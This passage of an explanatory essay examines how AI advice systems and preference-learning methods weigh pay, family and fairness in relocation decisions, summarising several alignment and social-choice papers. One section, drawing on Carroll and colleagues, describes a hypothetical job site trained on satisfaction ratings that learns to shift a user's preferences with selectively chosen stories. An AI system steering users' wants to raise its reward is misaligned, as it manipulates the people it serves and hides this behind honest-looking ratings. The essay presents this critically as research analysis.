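Researchers do not seem to have published a test of how language models weigh pay against family when people ask whether to relocate. They could run one fairly easily by writing thousands of versions of the machinist's question that differ only in the raise, her mother's health, her age and whether she mentions the pay first. For each combination of the other details, they could find the raise at which a model starts to recommend moving. They could then use economists' choice models to convert the answers into an implied price for living near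 one's mother. If that price fell by half when she mentioned the pay first, users would have good reason to distrust the advice.

### When advice changes the attachment

All of these methods assume that the machinist's attachment stays the same while the system studies it. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) instead model a person whose reward function can change, partly because of what the AI system does. They show that common training methods can then reward a system for changing people in ways those people may not want.

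Suppose developers train a job site to maximise its users' total monthly satisfaction. The machinist is restless and rates each month 5 out of 10, for a total of 60 over a year. The site could fill her page with stories about people who regretted moving to the city. She dislikes them and rates the first month 3, but then stops thinking about the city and rates each of the other eleven months 7. The total is 80, so training favours showing the stories. Every rating is honest, and her next refusal will look like proof that the site predicted her preferences correctly.

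Judging everything by what the user wanted at the start also has problems, although it seems to remove the reason to change her. If she starts out devoted to the town, the system would try to keep her devoted even if she later had good reason to leave. Carroll and colleagues adapt another example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate a poet's life. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, unhappy. A machinist who longs for the city but would hate living there is in the same position.

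Judging the system by what the user thinks at the end is even riskier, because any manipulation counts as a success if it leaves her satisfied. Developers could also have the system plan only a short way ahead. That prevents slow persuasion, but some harmful influence works immediately, such as clickbait that gets attention now even though it loses trust later.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible targets for an AI system and find that each either permits undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious. The most cautious, "unambiguous desirability", allows a course of action only if every version of the person who could result would consider it at least as good as the system doing nothing.

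This test seems to give reasonable answers in the machinist's case. An honest comparison of housing costs would probably pass, since she could be glad of it whether she stayed or left. Daily reminders of the $12,000 would fail because she would resent them if she stayed. A campaign to persuade her to stay would also fail, because she would object to it if she might otherwise have left.

It is less clear what doing nothing means for a job site, because some listing has to come first and leaving out city jobs also shapes what she wants. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this baseline is hard to define. A partial answer is to let her choose how the site orders its listings.

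The site could also show every user a few city jobs chosen at random, so it would notice if someone changed her mind. Rawat points out that reinforcement learning researchers can usually create the variation they need in a simulator, whereas economists have to work with choices people made for unrecorded reasons. Random listings would let a job site create some variation of its own, though it should tell users that it does this.

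### Whose preferences count in policy for many people

A policy model has to combine the preferences of people who disagree, and the usual training methods do this in a way that few developers choose deliberately. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's feedback but that the model can't see. Its example is a hypothetical college-advice chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most users prefer not to read about a grant for poor students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This benefits the majority slightly but does great harm to the students who need the grant.

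Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the others. A vote records which option someone prefers but not how much it matters to her. Suppose a state's website asks workers whether it should display a page on relocation grants. The 11% who are stuck would each gain 20 units from it, and everyone else would lose 1 unit because it clutters the site. The average gain is 1.3 units per person, but the page loses the vote by 89% to 11%. They also prove that even unlimited comparisons of this kind can't always reveal which option has the higher average benefit.

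To address this, they have the model estimate a range of values for each option. They tested the method on a dataset in which some people judged chatbot answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. In one version of the method, the information the model could see explained 89% of the variation in value for the helpfulness judgements and 77% for the harmlessness judgements, but only 53% for the two combined. A developer could therefore detect that information was missing without knowing what it was. If the range for relocation grants were unusually wide, the developer would have reason to find out who wants them.

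Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an outcome's features. Under that assumption, training a model on pooled choices has the same average effect on each person as randomly picking one of the people who gave feedback for each question and doing what that person would choose. A small group with a strong preference can then lose badly to a majority that hardly cares.

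They propose welfare floors, which limit how much anyone can lose. In a hypothetical town, 47% of workers are rooted, 42% are mobile and 11% are stuck, and a planner must divide a budget between local projects and relocation grants. Compared with an even split, if the planner spends everything locally, each rooted worker gains 3 units of welfare, each mobile worker gains 1 and each stuck worker loses 8. The average gain is 0.95, so a planner who maximised the average would offer no grants. If nobody may lose more than 2 units, the planner can spend at most 62.5% locally, and the average gain falls to about 0.24. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a floor has the same effect as giving extra weight to the people it protects, which here means counting each stuck worker about twice.

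Wojtowicz and colleagues also compared methods using the preferences of 2,387 people who had rated chatbot answers. Both pooled training and maximising average welfare left some people worse off than a model that chose at random would have. Floors prevented this but lowered the average somewhat, mostly because a few people's limits were hard to meet. They don't say who should set the floors, but they point out that pooled training already weights people according to who supplies the feedback. In a declining town, the feedback would come from people who still live there, leaving out those who had moved away and children who might want to leave in ten years.

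An agency could also save money by having a language model guess residents' answers from their profiles and checking only some of the guesses. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for choosing which guesses to check. It prioritizes questions where the guess is probably wrong, people whom the model currently represents badly, and any group the designer considers especially important. In tests on artificial personas, training a model with true answers to 20% of the questions produced 75–86% of the average improvement expected from true answers to all of them.

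When the designer doubled the weight on a chosen tenth of the personas and gave no priority to badly represented people, the data described the chosen group 9 to 10 percentage points more accurately but described the average persona and the worst-represented ones less accurately. An agency that gave extra weight to stuck workers would face a similar trade-off.

Ding and colleagues call this accuracy "utility", but it measures how well the data represents a person's preferences, not how well off that person is. If a model correctly predicts that a worker who is unable to move will refuse every offer, it represents her choices perfectly but gives an agency no reason to help her. The agency should therefore spend part of its budget asking people what is stopping them from moving.

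### Supporting places or helping people leave

Policy-makers may soon face these choices in places where AI replaces workers. By May 2026, the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas had linked about 49,000 of that year's layoffs to AI, compared with about 55,000 in all of 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Some of these layoffs were at technology firms that cut staff to pay for more AI investment. Fortune warns that cities and suburbs with many office jobs could decline as factory towns did.

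*Why AI Could Create More Places Like Youngstown, Ohio* (Jick and Usher, 2026) presents the former steel city as a symbol of what can happen when "America stands idly by" during an abrupt economic change. People can accept this argument against doing nothing and still disagree about what to do instead. Some want to support struggling places. Brookings' *How new governors and legislators can ready their states*, for instance, urges states to build AI economies on workers' skills, adoption by local industries and physical infrastructure. Others would rather help people move to places that already have jobs.

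The best argument for supporting places is that many residents won't leave. Nearly half of Americans call themselves rooted, and workers in areas affected by the rise in Chinese imports became less likely to leave for other labour markets. Relocation grants would do little for most of these workers. But stuck workers may need only modest help to leave, and young people can gain a lot from moving. A local subsidy may fail to bring employers back, or the jobs it attracts may go to newcomers.

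AI could strengthen either case, depending on where the jobs disappear. If the losses are concentrated in a few cities, helping people move to other cities makes sense. If AI replaces the same office work everywhere at once, relocation grants would send people to places with the same problem. A model trained on data from factory towns might also overestimate how attached office workers are to their cities, because graduates moved more after the import shock while workers without degrees moved less.

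An agency could avoid some of the guesswork about who is stuck and who is rooted by giving each displaced worker the same sum to spend either on moving or on training and childcare at home. Stuck workers could use it to leave, and rooted workers could stay without giving up help. But people's choices would still affect their neighbours, as in the imagined town where each family gained by leaving but all of them lost when everyone left.

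The agency's forecasts could also change what people choose. If it predicted publicly that a town would shrink, employers might stop investing and families with good prospects elsewhere might leave first. The forecast would then come true, and a model retrained on the people who remained would overestimate how attached the town's residents had been. Before publishing such a forecast, the agency should ask residents what would persuade them to stay.
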